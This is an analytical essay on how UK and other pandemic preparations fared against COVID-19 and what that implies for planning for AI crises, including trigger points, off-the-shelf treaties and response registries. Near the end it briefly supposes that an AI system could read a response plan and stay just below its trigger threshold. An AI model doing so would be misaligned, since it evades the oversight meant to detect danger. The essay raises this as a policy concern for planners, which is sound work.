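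REMAP-CAP, an international trial of pneumonia treatments, had been running since before the pandemic and was designed to switch to a pandemic disease. It enrolled its first COVID-19 patient on 9 March 2020, ten days before RECOVERY, but by mid-June only about 400 patients had joined its comparison of steroids. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* cites complaints from the trial's researchers that there had been little urgency about pandemic preparedness before 2020 and that the trial paid hospitals poorly.

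RECOVERY probably got a drug to test, a dose and an experienced researcher from ASAP. Its speed seems to have come mainly from its simple design and a health service in which almost every hospital could take part.

### From a draft influenza bill to the Coronavirus Act

After Exercise Cygnus, British officials drafted a law for a severe influenza pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (2023) is a version of that draft from 21 January 2020, ten days before England confirmed its first cases. Its 22 clauses would let former nurses and other professionals register quickly, simplify the paperwork for deaths and cremations, relax councils' duties to assess people who need care, and allow ministers to close schools.

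The legal powers needed in a pandemic hardly depend on which virus is spreading. An early government note, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), described the legal needs of a widespread outbreak as "not fundamentally distinct" from those of an influenza pandemic. On 9 March, Katharine Hammond and Mark Sweeney of the Cabinet Secretariat wrote that the new bill was based on the draft influenza bill.

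UK Parliament's *Coronavirus Bill Explanatory Notes* (2020) list powers over gatherings, ports and potentially infectious people, as well as court hearings by video, the postponement of elections and changes to sick pay. The drafters had to add all of these to the January draft, and the final Act had 102 sections. Some of the additions may have drawn on earlier work, because departments had to reconsider measures they had rejected for the influenza bill.

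The government introduced the bill on 19 March. The Commons passed it on 23 March and the Lords on 25 March. It became law that day, six days before the deadline that Hammond and Sweeney had set.

Critics objected that MPs had one day to debate more than 300 pages of emergency powers. In Wales, the Senedd (2020) recorded that its committees would not examine the bill in the usual way, and left scrutiny to one full session on 24 March. Officials had warned in the early note that legislating in haste was itself controversial. Under pressure from MPs, the government added a Commons vote every six months on whether to keep the temporary powers, but MPs could only accept or reject them as a whole.

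Earlier scrutiny of the draft could have reduced this problem. Officials had been working on it for about three years, but Parliament had not examined it. If ministers had published it in 2018 or 2019, committees could have questioned the plans for social care and mental health before the epidemic began.

The Act was also less central to the response than its name suggests. Sinclair, writing for the Legal Action Group, points out that the lockdown rules of 26 March used powers in the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. Parliament had widened that law in 2008, after SARS, to cover any infection or contamination. The House of Commons Library (2020) notes that ministers had already used it on 10 February for the first coronavirus regulations. The lockdown, the most drastic measure of the pandemic, therefore relied on a general law that had been in its current form for 12 years. Scrutiny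 was even weaker than for the Coronavirus Act, because MPs did not debate the lockdown rules until May.

Parts of the new Act went unused or were misapplied. The government never brought the Act's changes to the detention of mental health patients into force in England, and dropped them that autumn. In May 2020, prosecutors reviewed the first 44 cases charged under the Act, all involving its powers over potentially infectious people, and found that every charge was wrong. Police had often confused the Act with the lockdown rules, so the errors reflect poor training at least as much as poor drafting.

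### Stockpiles

Britain had built up a stockpile of protective equipment after the 2009 influenza pandemic. In February 2020, officials merged it with another assembled for leaving the European Union, and hospitals used both. Hallett (2026), in *Module 5 Report*, explains why the stockpile ran short so quickly.

Some of the faults came from assuming that the pandemic would be influenza. The health department planned for a 15-week wave and expected only hospital staff treating patients with symptoms to need the protective equipment. But people without symptoms could spread COVID-19, so staff needed protection around many more patients. Care homes and family doctors also needed equipment, and the department had expected them to buy their own.

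Other faults in the stockpiles would have mattered just as much in an influenza pandemic. England had 3.8 million masks in January 2020, but officials expected only 1.3 million to be in date and usable by April. Wales had no in-date masks of the most protective type. In October 2019, England had 21.9% of its target for aprons and 24.4% for gloves. Expert advisers had recommended buying 20 million gowns in June 2019, but the board responsible did not discuss this until October, and the stockpile had no gowns until February 2020. On 19 March, the Cabinet Office calculated that England's aprons and some types of mask would run out in less than two weeks.

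Getting the supplies out of storage was also slow. England kept all its supplies in one warehouse in Merseyside, and workers had to move whole pallets to other sites before they could break them up for delivery.

The government had tried to save on storage by signing contracts with suppliers who would deliver more equipment in an emergency. Staff checked every six months that the suppliers could do so, and activated the contracts on 31 January. The suppliers failed to deliver, because every country wanted the same goods at once and many of those goods came from China. Officials had no backup plan, and bought equipment at market prices, however high. The UK's four governments wasted almost £10 billion of the £14.9 billion they spent on protective equipment, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 'In Brief' summary* (2026) and the full report.

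The masks were the right item to stock but were in poor condition. The antiviral drugs were in better condition because health officials regularly replaced old stock, but the drugs did nothing against a coronavirus.

### Large measures with little behind them

Much less preparation had gone into the measures that changed most people's lives. The government announced on 20 March 2020 that it would pay 80% of the wages of employees with no work to do, and employers could claim the money from 20 April. Officials could build the scheme in a month partly because employers had been reporting their payrolls to the tax office every payday since 2013. The tax office had no equivalent record for self-employed people, who had to wait until May for a scheme that was based on old tax returns and excluded many of them.

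The government had partly prepared for school closures. The January draft contained a legal power to close schools, but most pupils went home on 20 March, five days before the Act became law. The government had no tested way to teach them remotely or to replace their exams. It used a formula to adjust that summer's grades, then abandoned the formula in August after protests.

Officials had to build most of the mass testing and tracing system from scratch. England's national tracing service opened on 28 May 2020, 11 weeks after officials had stopped tracing contacts in the community. The testing and tracing programme cost more than £25 billion. Most travellers arriving from abroad had to isolate at home from 8 June, and England did not open quarantine hotels until February 2021, although participants in Exercise Alice had discussed them in 2016.

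One likely reason for this difference is that a small group of specialists can finish a research protocol or a draft clause without upsetting anyone. A wage scheme or a quarantine system requires ministers to commit money and risk political damage for an emergency that may never happen.

### Which preparations carried over

The table lists the main items. Ages are approximate and run to the start of 2020.

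| Item | How specific to influenza | Age | Used against COVID-19? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChAdOx1 vaccine platform | Not specific | 8 years | Yes |
| Stabilised coronavirus spike | Not specific; developed for MERS | 3 years | Yes, in the mRNA vaccines |
| ISARIC protocol | Not specific | 7 years | Yes, almost unchanged |
| ASAP steroid trial | Written for influenza, but the drug was not | 8 years | In part, within RECOVERY |
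| Blood sample survey | Written for influenza, but the method was general | 8 years | No, fieldwork stopped |
| Public health powers in the 1984 Act | Not specific | 12 years since revision | Yes, for the lockdown |
| Draft influenza bill | Mostly in name | 3 years | Yes, with large additions; some powers never used |
| Protective equipment | General items, but quantities set for influenza | 10 years | Yes, but much was missing or out of date |
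| Emergency supply contracts | Not specific | Unclear | Activated, but suppliers failed |
| Antiviral stockpile | Entirely specific | Over 10 years, with stock renewed | No |
| Power to close schools | Not specific | 3 years, as a draft | Schools closed before it was law |
| Wage support, mass testing, border quarantine | | Little or nothing ready | Improvised in 2020 and 2021 |

How general a measure was seems to have mattered more than how recent it was. The 1984 Act and ChAdOx1 were among the older measures and both proved important, whereas the antivirals were well maintained but useless. But a general measure still failed if it depended on something the pandemic disrupted, such as home visits or international trade.

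A list like this overstates how often prepared measures prove useful, because people seldom write about the ones that went unused. After Cygnus, for instance, officials wrote two papers on how to ration hospital care and expand social care in an extreme pandemic. The government had published neither when it wrote its 2020 review of the Cygnus lessons, so outsiders had little chance at the time to judge how useful they were. CEPI's early funding covered vaccines against MERS, Lassa and Nipah, and only the MERS work closely resembled what was needed in 2020. The Lassa and Nipah vaccines may still prove valuable, but they would not appear in a history of COVID-19.

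Public inquiries create the opposite bias because they look for failures, and so give more attention to expired masks than to supplies that arrived on time. The dormant studies are the best protection against both biases, because Simpson, Beever and colleagues described the programme in print before anyone knew which parts would be needed.

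## Why detailed plans fail: the theory of planning under uncertainty

Most of the measures that carried over to COVID-19 were general, and governments dropped much of the detailed influenza planning around them. Long before 2020, sociologists, soldiers and policy analysts had tried to explain why detailed plans fail in an emergency. Some blamed the motives of the people who commission plans, and others blamed the habit of planning for a single forecast.

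### Plans that reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke studied plans for disasters that nobody had experience managing. He called them "fantasy documents" because planners promised things they had no known way of doing. Regulators tried to convince the public that everyone could leave Long Island after a nuclear accident, and oil executives promised to collect 10 million gallons of spilled oil from the sea. The US Postal Service planned how to deliver mail after a nuclear war, including who would replace managers killed in the attack, and members of Congress asked in the early 1980s who would be left to write or read letters.

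In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) explains that planners arrive at such promises by borrowing from a disaster they understand. Electricity companies often restore power after storms, so they used their plans for natural disasters as blueprints for a reactor accident. Managers could then describe an event with unknown consequences as an acceptable risk.

Part of the British record fits this well. Officials who said "ready for flu, ready for anything" were borrowing in the same way, and for 11 years the national risk assessments cited a contingency plan for SARS that Hallett doubted had ever existed. RUSI's *Pandemic Preparedness in UK National Security Documents*, a commentary from a defence think tank, also contrasts how regularly pandemics appeared in security documents with the weak response in 2020. But influenza planners did have past pandemics to learn from, and a plan meant to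 reassure people probably would not have told local officials to prepare for up to 315,000 extra deaths.

Guillén complains that Clarke wavers over whether fantasy documents have no effect or make disasters worse. The argument for harm is that people who believe in a plan become less vigilant, learn less and neglect prevention. Hancock testified that he had found the existence of a pandemic readiness board "reassuring", which is a small piece of evidence for this argument.

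### Plans written to satisfy a mandate

Glock traces the American plans to federal money. As grants to states and cities grew from the 1930s, Congress worried that recipients were spending them on haphazard projects, and began to require plans. Similarly, a state that wants federal disaster aid must certify that its request conforms to its emergency plan, which since 2006 has had to cover the rescue of pets. In 2016, HHS required emergency plans from most health care providers. It estimated that they would spend 3 million hours and $300 million on the plans, and another $100 million each year after that, but could not estimate how many lives this would save. Massachusetts requires some companies to have a certified plan for reducing toxic chemicals, but does not require them to follow it.

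Each mandate tends to bring its own office and funding, so officials end up with several plans and no one with the authority to choose between them. Weeks into the COVID-19 outbreak, the Trump administration wrote a new plan of more than 100 pages that mentioned only one earlier plan, and only in passing. FEMA later concluded that federal pandemic planning had not accounted for shortages or for several agencies working together.

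Glock also compares CDC's 2017 guidance with what Americans were eventually told to do. The guidance advised against masks for healthy people, emphasised disinfecting surfaces, and suggested keeping three feet apart. It included neither mass testing nor long, compulsory lockdowns. CDC reversed its advice on masks in April 2020 and later put less emphasis on surfaces. The White House's 2006 plan recommended "carefully weighing competing interests". Glock counts both documents against planning, but they have opposite faults, since CDC's advice was too closely fitted to influenza and the White House's was too vague to guide anyone.

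Mandates cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain had a single national strategy that did not depend on federal grants, and it failed too. Glock's best example of successful improvisation is Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme. Officials created it in 2020 without a plan, but they used purchasing powers that Congress had given HHS in 2006 and vaccine designs that researchers had been developing for years. Glock says his evidence shows that plans had little effect, not that they did harm.

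### Eisenhower's remark

Defenders of planning often quote President Dwight Eisenhower: "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." According to the Eisenhower Library, he said this on 14 November 1957 in a speech to the National Defense Executive Reserve, civilian executives whom the government could call on in a national emergency. He said he had heard it long before in the army. WIST (2010), a quotations website, traces the version in which plans are "useless" and planning "indispensable" to Richard Nixon's 1962 book *Six Crises*.

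*Quote of the day from Ike* (Chemjobber, 2015) reproduces a passage in which Eisenhower describes map exercises at the army's staff college in Leavenworth. Before the United States entered the First World War, officers there used maps of Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne. Reformers thought it silly to use maps of places where the army was unlikely to fight, and replaced them with maps of Leavenworth and Gettysburg. About two years later, the army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne. Eisenhower concluded that emergencies are by definition unexpected, so the first thing to do is throw out the plans, but that people who have not been planning "can't start to work, intelligently at least".

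The story supports his conclusion less well than he seems to have thought. Officers trained on the old maps would have known the ground, so what they had studied mattered as well as the practice itself.

His remark contains a testable claim, that planning helps because of what the planners learn. If so, a country should benefit from experienced planners even after it discards their plan, and should gain little from a plan whose authors have left. The pandemic offers some support for both predictions. South Korean officials could soon use the testing method from their December 2019 exercise, while some American health departments had lost the person who knew their vaccine plan.

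Knowledge was not enough in England, however, where Chris Whitty had taken part in Exercise Alice but still lacked the contact database its participants had asked for. Some knowledge also takes too long to gather once a crisis has begun. *Even When Plans Are Useless, Planning Is Indispensable* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2020) gives the example of a company with thousands of suppliers, which must map their factories and warehouses beforehand to find out quickly which products a shutdown will affect.

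Planning can also make people slower to change their minds. An article in the New Statesman argued that "plans exert power over people", and that British advisers had found it hard to break with the influenza strategy. It cited research showing that European governments with less sophisticated administrations, such as those of Lithuania, Cyprus and Bulgaria, reacted fastest. This is weak evidence against planning, because many such governments had influenza plans too and may simply have had less confidence in them.

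### Comparing options across many futures

Eisenhower's advice does not help a government decide what to buy before an emergency. A conventional analysis estimates how likely each kind of emergency is, then chooses the option with the best expected result. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sets out an alternative called robust decision making for situations of deep uncertainty, in which experts do not know the probabilities or cannot agree on them. Pandemics fit this description. Derbyshire points out in *Increasing Preparedness for Extreme Events using Plausibility‐Based Scenario Planning* that they are inevitable in the long run, but their exact nature, timing and impact are uncertain.

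Analysts using this method start with the options instead of a forecast. They run a computer model of each option many times under different assumptions and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then revise or combine the options to address those weaknesses. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the goal as better decisions rather than better predictions. In an early application, analysts compared carbon taxes and technology subsidies in 1,611 simulated futures. All of these matched the world's economic history from 1950 to 2000, but their projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. A combination of taxes and subsidies performed well across them.

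Analysts often compare options by their regret, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best one available in the same future:

regret = loss from the chosen option − smallest loss from any option in that future

The table applies this to pandemics, with invented numbers. Each loss combines deaths, economic damage and the cost of preparation on a single scale, with regret in brackets. The influenza plan consists mainly of antiviral drugs, vaccine contracts and a timetable of measures. The general capacity consists of laboratories, contact tracers and places for people to isolate.

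| Option | Influenza | Coronavirus | Virus spread by touch | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed influenza plan | 40 (0) | 90 (50) | 60 (30) | 50 |
| General testing and isolation capacity | 70 (30) | 40 (0) | 30 (0) | 30 |
| No preparation | 100 (60) | 100 (60) | 55 (25) | 60 |

The influenza plan is slightly worse than no preparation against the virus spread by touch, because the money spent on drugs is wasted. General capacity is never more than 30 points worse than the best option, so a government that mainly wants to avoid a large mistake would choose it.

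A government that is willing to estimate probabilities might choose differently. Let *p* be the probability that the next pandemic is influenza, and suppose the other two pathogens are equally likely. Compared with the general capacity, the influenza plan saves 30 points if the pandemic is influenza. Otherwise it costs an extra 50 or 30 points, or 40 on average. It therefore has the lower expected loss if:

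30*p* > 40(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 40/70, or about 57%

If all non-influenza pandemics were caused by coronaviruses, the threshold would be 62.5%. The pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 were all influenza, so a planner in 2011 might reasonably have put *p* at 80%. The influenza plan would then have an expected loss of 47, compared with 63 for the general capacity. On these numbers, planning for influenza was a sensible choice, even though the next pandemic was caused by a coronavirus.

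A government can also split its budget between the two kinds of preparation. Suppose its losses are then 55, 55 and 40. Its largest regret falls to 15, and this mixture has the lowest expected loss if *p* is between about 45% and 65%.

Using this method would have made it harder for British officials to overlook the gap in their risk assessment between a small outbreak and an enormous influenza pandemic. However, analysts can compare only the options someone has thought of. Blanco-Jimenez (2021), in *Why didn't pandemic planning anticipate the need for lockdowns*, notes that governments had several plans for a fast-spreading respiratory disease but did not anticipate lockdowns or travel restrictions in any of them. A computer comparison of the measures in those plans would have left out some of the most important measures governments later used.

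### Signposts and triggers

Governments can also leave some choices until they know more. *Dynamic Adaptive Planning (DAP)* (Walker, Marchau and Kwakkel, 2019) describes how to write a plan that allows for this. Planners first identify the assumptions that would make the plan fail if they were wrong. For each one that remains uncertain, they choose a signpost (information to monitor) and a trigger (the level at which officials must act). In an example based loosely on Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, managers prepare designs for a new runway immediately but build it only if conditions show that they need it. If events overturn the plan's basic assumptions, planners reassess the whole plan, using what they have learned.

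A pandemic plan of this kind might have stated the assumption that people without symptoms rarely spread the virus, with studies of infected households as the signpost for checking it. If people without symptoms turned out to cause more than, say, 20% of infections, officials would start testing people who felt well. The plan could leave open which test to use and whom to test first.

Planners can leave details open and still do some of the work in advance. Walker and colleagues recommend preparing the responses early, including any studies, engineering designs, and political and financial arrangements, and saving them until a trigger occurs.

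South Korea came closest to this approach, with its alert scale and its procedure for approving tests. Britain's 2011 strategy also had triggers, but the first one depended on influenza. New Zealand had no trigger for ending its elimination strategy.

Choosing good signposts is difficult. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* recommends judging them by criteria such as whether they are measurable, timely, reliable and convincing. Britain had so little data in March 2020 that even a well-chosen trigger might have gone off late. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false alarms damage credibility, missed alarms let harm build up, and monitoring systems decay without continuous investment.

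### The case for detail

Many critics of detailed plans want governments to invest in flexibility. The Conversation's *COVID*, an article about the failings of British planning, recommends "dynamic capability", a business term for an organisation's ability to rearrange its assets and procedures quickly. *Building emergency planning scenarios for viral pandemics* similarly describes planning as a process in which officials start with flexible plans and adapt them as the disease develops.

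A finance ministry cannot buy flexibility in general, and an auditor cannot count it. Someone has to decide how many gowns to order, which powers to put in a draft law and what people should do in an exercise. Hallett could measure England's shortage of aprons because officials had set a target. If the plan had only called for adequate supplies, it would have been much harder to prove that anyone had failed to provide them.

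Detailed plans also work better for familiar problems. Glock accepts that some plans improve responses, and distinguishes speculative long-term plans from food safety plans, which often set out specific steps for a few clearly identifiable problems. Clarke, too, described disasters in which realistic planning reduced harm.

Defenders of detail also argue that officials can adapt a plan that proves wrong. The comparison in the regret table depends heavily on how fast they can do so. Suppose they could adapt the influenza plan fast enough to reduce its loss from 90 to 60 against the coronavirus, and from 60 to 45 against the virus spread by touch. It would then have a lower expected loss than the general capacity if the probability of influenza was above about 37%. Its largest regret would be 20, compared with 30 for the general capacity, so even a government that mainly wanted to avoid a large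 mistake would prefer it.

How easily officials could adapt in 2020 depended on what they had to change. They could quickly expand a draft law or change a strategy's aim, but they could not quickly build the tracing service that Britain's influenza planners had left out.

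## What the pandemic record implies for AI crisis planning

People who want governments to prepare for an AI crisis often cite COVID-19 as a warning. The pandemic supports some kinds of preparation more than others, because some advance work on pandemics saved months in 2020 and some was useless.

### The case for starting early

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could soon take over much of scientific research. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI that does research speeds up its own improvement and technological change in general. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that if current trends continue until AI research effort matches human effort, AI effort will then be growing at least 25-fold a year, enough for a century of technological progress in under ten years. To illustrate this pace,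 they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. On that timeline, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people should leave some of these problems to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, for example, because it will probably come late in the intelligence explosion. But some dangers, such as a small group using AI to seize power, could arrive before AI can help. Other dangers come late, but the chance to deal with them ends early. A treaty can take years to negotiate, and officials need time to learn a subject. Elections and appointments held before superintelligence arrives will also decide who is in charge when it does.

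The argument about time lags fits the pandemic record well, because in March 2020 Britain most lacked laboratories and contact tracers, which take a long time to build up.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that rivals can make some agreements only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of developing superintelligence first, and each values a share *x* of the world's resources at √*x*, so that the first gains matter most. They can race for everything, or agree beforehand that the loser will get 20%:

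value of racing = 0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0 = 0.50

value of the agreement = 0.5 × √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.2 ≈ 0.67

Both countries prefer to agree in advance to share, but the winner would later prefer to break the agreement, because keeping everything is worth 1 and sharing is worth only 0.89. The agreement therefore needs a means of enforcement. Britain's emergency contracts for protective equipment are a discouraging precedent, since suppliers promised the goods before they were needed and then failed to deliver them once demand was widespread.

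Another of their proposals is a trigger point. If AI improves gradually, people may never agree that something serious is happening, so governments could choose a sign in advance, such as AI having automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. WHO's declaration of an international public health emergency on 30 January 2020 was a sign of this kind, but many governments did little for weeks. South Korea used its own alert scale to decide what to do next. A trigger point for AI would probably need to come with specific duties, and with someone outside the AI companies who could measure how much of their research AI was doing.

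### The case for waiting

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord made an influential argument for delaying work on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential). He wrote that people see the near future more clearly than the distant future. Someone who spends ten years on one danger may learn later that it was the wrong danger, that others would have done the work anyway, or that new tools have made it easy. He thought that specific research done far in advance might plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value it would have if done later.

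This problem affects general resources much less, because people can redirect money, skills and political influence as they learn more. Ord also made an exception for work that has to be done in many successive stages.

The British antiviral stockpile, which was useless against a coronavirus, is a good example of what Ord had in mind. The work on the MERS spike protein was also specific to one disease, yet it was vital to the mRNA vaccines. Ord could reasonably count this among his exceptions, since vaccine development has many stages. His factor of ten was a guess, and the pandemic record doesn't help to measure it.

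The argument also weakens as the danger gets closer. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave AI an even chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040, and the median leading researcher gave the same chance by 2050. He was therefore discounting work for nearsightedness over 25 to 35 years, and 12 of those years have passed. His *Broad Timelines* argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for this uncertainty. In July 2026 he told the podcast host Wiblin that an intelligence explosion was possible but unlikely, and that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away.

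Ord, MacAskill and Moorhouse would all invest early in skills and better decision-making. They differ mainly over how much specific work to do now.

The harm in Britain's pandemic response probably came from ministers' belief that the country was well prepared, which kept them from asking what was missing. Some people have suggested in online debates that Britain's influenza strategy was worse than no plan. There is some evidence for this, because the response largely matched the strategy until 12 March 2020, and the delay probably led to many deaths. But Norway had a similar plan and closed its schools that same day, so a bad plan does not have to hold a government back. Britain would also still have lacked mass testing if it had dropped the strategy in 2019.

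### Treaties on the shelf

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, says the American and Chinese governments are unlikely to accept binding rules on AI in normal times. Wilkinson and colleagues hope that a crisis would open a policy window, a short period when governments can adopt a measure that was politically impossible before.

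The paper compares three earlier crises. In 2008, all the major economies were in trouble at once, and central banks and finance ministries already had the powers and expertise to act together. In 2017, the WannaCry attack locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. British experts in government and business coordinated informally, and the government later reorganised how it handled cyber crises. The paper uses COVID-19 as its example of an "improvised" response and of the failure that AI governance must avoid. Governments acted separately and blamed each other, and the crisis produced few lasting international mechanisms.

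Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend off-the-shelf treaties. Governments would agree in advance on a treaty's scope and main obligations, but write it in modules so that they could pick the parts that suited the crisis. Existing institutions would enforce it where possible. Governments would also agree on red lines, such as using AI to design a biological weapon, and crossing one would activate a particular protocol. Their precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, an agreement to phase down a group of refrigerant gases. An American-led draft had been ready for years before enough countries supported it.

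The Coronavirus Act is good evidence that a prepared draft saves time. But one government could pass it alone, whereas a treaty needs the consent of rivals who may be blaming each other for the crisis. The Kigali Amendment is a closer parallel because it required agreement between governments, but they reached it through ordinary negotiation, so it does not show that a draft would speed up agreement in an emergency.

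Improvisation also worked better within countries than the label suggests, as New Zealand and Norway showed. Wilkinson and colleagues mainly criticise the international response, and that criticism is fair. But their analysis gives some reason for pessimism about AI. They conclude that a crisis is least likely to produce agreement when people dispute its origin, distrust the experts or can blame a particular country, and an AI crisis could easily meet all three conditions.

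### A registry of responses

AI companies' safety policies focus mostly on preventing harm. Mengesha objects that they contain triggers for a company's own safeguards but do not explain how companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would respond together if prevention failed. In a crisis, these organisations would discuss the most important questions for the first time.

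Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish scenarios, and each organisation would file an if-then plan for them, giving the threshold at which it would act, what it would do and what resources it had committed. Registry staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies that filed good plans might receive lighter regulation or access to public computing power. They could also put up a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own threshold was reached.

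The International Health Regulations, the pandemic precedent, oblige states to report outbreaks to WHO within a fixed time. In 2020, everyone received the warning, but responses differed widely. This supports Mengesha's view that organisations should file their responses as well as their triggers.

A registry could also fill with plans that nobody could carry out, or that existed only in name, as Britain's SARS plan may have. The authority would have to test the plans in drills, which Mengesha's proposal includes, and check that the promised resources existed.

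Comparing plans might reveal problems that no single organisation could see. Britain's emergency equipment suppliers, for instance, all depended on the same strained world market. Two AI companies might both rely on the same cloud provider for spare capacity, and would learn this from the registry before an emergency.

### Borrowing from American pandemic law

Akash Wasil argues in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* that the US government has put more effort into detecting dangerous AI than into deciding how to respond to it. If a government test showed that a new model could help build weapons of mass destruction, officials would have to prepare a response quickly. He proposes borrowing from the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which Congress passed after COVID-19 struck. The act created a White House office to advise the president, clarify which agency does what, and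 run drills.

Confusion over who was in charge hurt the American response, so the case for settling roles in advance is strong. A place in the White House is a weaker safeguard, because the National Security Council's 2016 playbook also came from there and the next administration set it aside. Drills have a poor record when nobody has to act on the findings, as in Britain before 2020. No pandemic has yet tested the Act, so it shows what Congress thought had gone wrong but not whether its provisions work.

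In *Handling Pandemic-Scale Cyber Threats*, Shostack and Dykstra (2024) use COVID-19 to think about computer emergencies that would force large numbers of people to live or work differently for at least a month. They focus particularly on events that violate a long-standing assumption. Pandemic planners had assumed that infectious people would have symptoms, and a comparable surprise in computer security might be the failure of a widely used encryption method. The pandemic supports this approach well, because Britain's case against contact tracing depended on assumptions about influenza that officials could have written down and checked. Shostack and Dykstra also warn that a computer emergency may come without the three months' notice that COVID-19 gave.

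### If events moved ten times faster

Britain's lockdown began 53 days after WHO declared an emergency. If everything had happened ten times faster, the government would have had:

53 / 10 = 5.3 days

The table does the same for other steps taken in 2020. The last column shows how quickly people would have had to finish each one to keep up with events.

| Step | Days taken in 2020 | Days available at ten times the pace |
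|---|---|---|
| Britain: introducing and passing the Coronavirus Act | 6 | 0.6 |
| South Korea: first case to first approved test kit | 15 | 1.5 |
| Britain: announcement of the wage scheme to first claims | 31 | 3.1 |
| England: end of community tracing to a national tracing service | 77 | 7.7 |
| Oxford vaccine: publication of the virus's genome to first trial dose | 104 | 10.4 |

A parliament could just about pass a finished bill in 14 hours, but not sensibly if officials still had to write it. Nobody could recruit a national tracing workforce in eight days. Delays would also do more harm. In the inquiry's modelling, a week's delay led to about 23,000 more deaths by July, and at ten times the pace a 17-hour delay would do the same harm.

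The factor of ten comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse's thought experiment and is not a forecast of any particular crisis. Some AI emergencies might develop over years and others within hours.

Having less time to improvise is a reason to prepare measures in advance, but faster change would also make their details out of date sooner. Britain's influenza strategy was nine years old in 2020. If change were ten times faster, as much would change in 11 months, and the equivalent of the three-yearly review Hallett recommended would be a review every 16 weeks.

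A rough calculation can combine the two effects. Suppose a ready measure saves officials 30 days of work. A detailed measure has a 10% chance of becoming obsolete in each year of ordinary change, and a general one a 1% chance. Then:

chance that it still fits = (1 − yearly chance of becoming obsolete)^(age in years × pace)

expected saving = chance that it still fits × 30 days × pace

The pace is 1 in ordinary times and 10 in the accelerated case, where each day of delay does ten times as much harm. Multiplying the days saved by the pace converts them to days at the pace of 2020. All these numbers are invented.

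| Age of the measure | Pace | Detailed: still fits | Detailed: days saved | General: still fits | General: days saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Ordinary | 90% | 27 | 99% | 30 |
| 1 year | Ten times faster | 35% | 105 | 90% | 271 |
| 5 years | Ordinary | 59% | 18 | 95% | 29 |
| 5 years | Ten times faster | 0.5% | 2 | 61% | 182 |

Faster change makes a detailed measure more valuable if it is a year old, but almost worthless if it is five years old. A general measure becomes more valuable at either age. So a government that expects very fast change should prepare more, concentrate on general measures and keep revising the detailed ones.

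The calculation rests on two important assumptions. The first is that change is equally fast for the whole life of the measure. If the acceleration began only a month before the crisis, an old plan would have aged at the ordinary rate until then. The second is that officials work no faster than in 2020. If AI helped them draft measures ten times as fast, having one ready would save only 3 days of work, and at the faster pace of change the year-old measures would be worth 10 and 27 days instead of 105 and 271. AI could speed up drafting much more easily than votes, recruitment or negotiations between governments, so preparation would remain most valuable for those.

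### Where the analogy is weak

During the first wave, AI researchers began arguing about what the pandemic implied for AI. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, a 2020 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, considers a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the world over years instead of suddenly. A slow takeoff is supposed to be safer because people can learn from earlier problems, act on warnings and agree in time that the danger is serious. The post points out that governments had all of these chances with COVID-19. They had dealt with SARS, and Western countries had at least a month of warning while the virus spread in China. Yet most did not stock up on protective equipment or expand testing, and people were still comparing the disease to influenza in March. The post argues that a slow takeoff is therefore unlikely to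 be much safer unless institutions improve.

South Korea and Taiwan complicate this argument, because they had learned a lot from MERS and SARS. According to a later addition to the post, governments generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than they had to the original virus. So institutions may be able to learn from small AI disasters, at least when the next disaster is similar.

Critics on the forum thought the comparison was too gloomy because most governments took about two months to act in early 2020, while AI developers in a slow takeoff would have years. One critic also expected weak and powerful AI systems to fail for much the same reasons, so people could study those reasons early. Another thought COVID-19 was more like a fast takeoff because the virus appeared suddenly. Defenders replied that coronaviruses were not new and that governments had failed at simple, foreseeable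 tasks such as storing masks.

The critics' best point was that a dangerous AI system exists only if someone builds it, and a company can stop training it. Governments can make pandemics less likely, but they cannot stop new viruses from emerging altogether. The pandemic offers little evidence on whether companies would stop training a dangerous system.

Influenza planners had records of centuries of past pandemics and still prepared for the wrong disease. AI planners have no comparable record from which to estimate probabilities, which strengthens the case for using methods such as robust decision making instead of planning for a single scenario. Wasil adds that AI threats are more varied than biological ones and that scientists understand AI systems less well.

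Unlike a virus, a hostile government, a criminal group or possibly an AI system could read a plan, learn what would trigger a response and stay just below that threshold. Under Mengesha's proposal, the scenarios could be public while access to the responses stayed restricted. But secrecy has drawbacks too, as it did when the British government kept the Cygnus report from care homes.

Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies hold most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. Officials in Exercise Cygnus had a similar problem with privately owned social care. A government might depend on a company even to learn that an AI crisis had begun.

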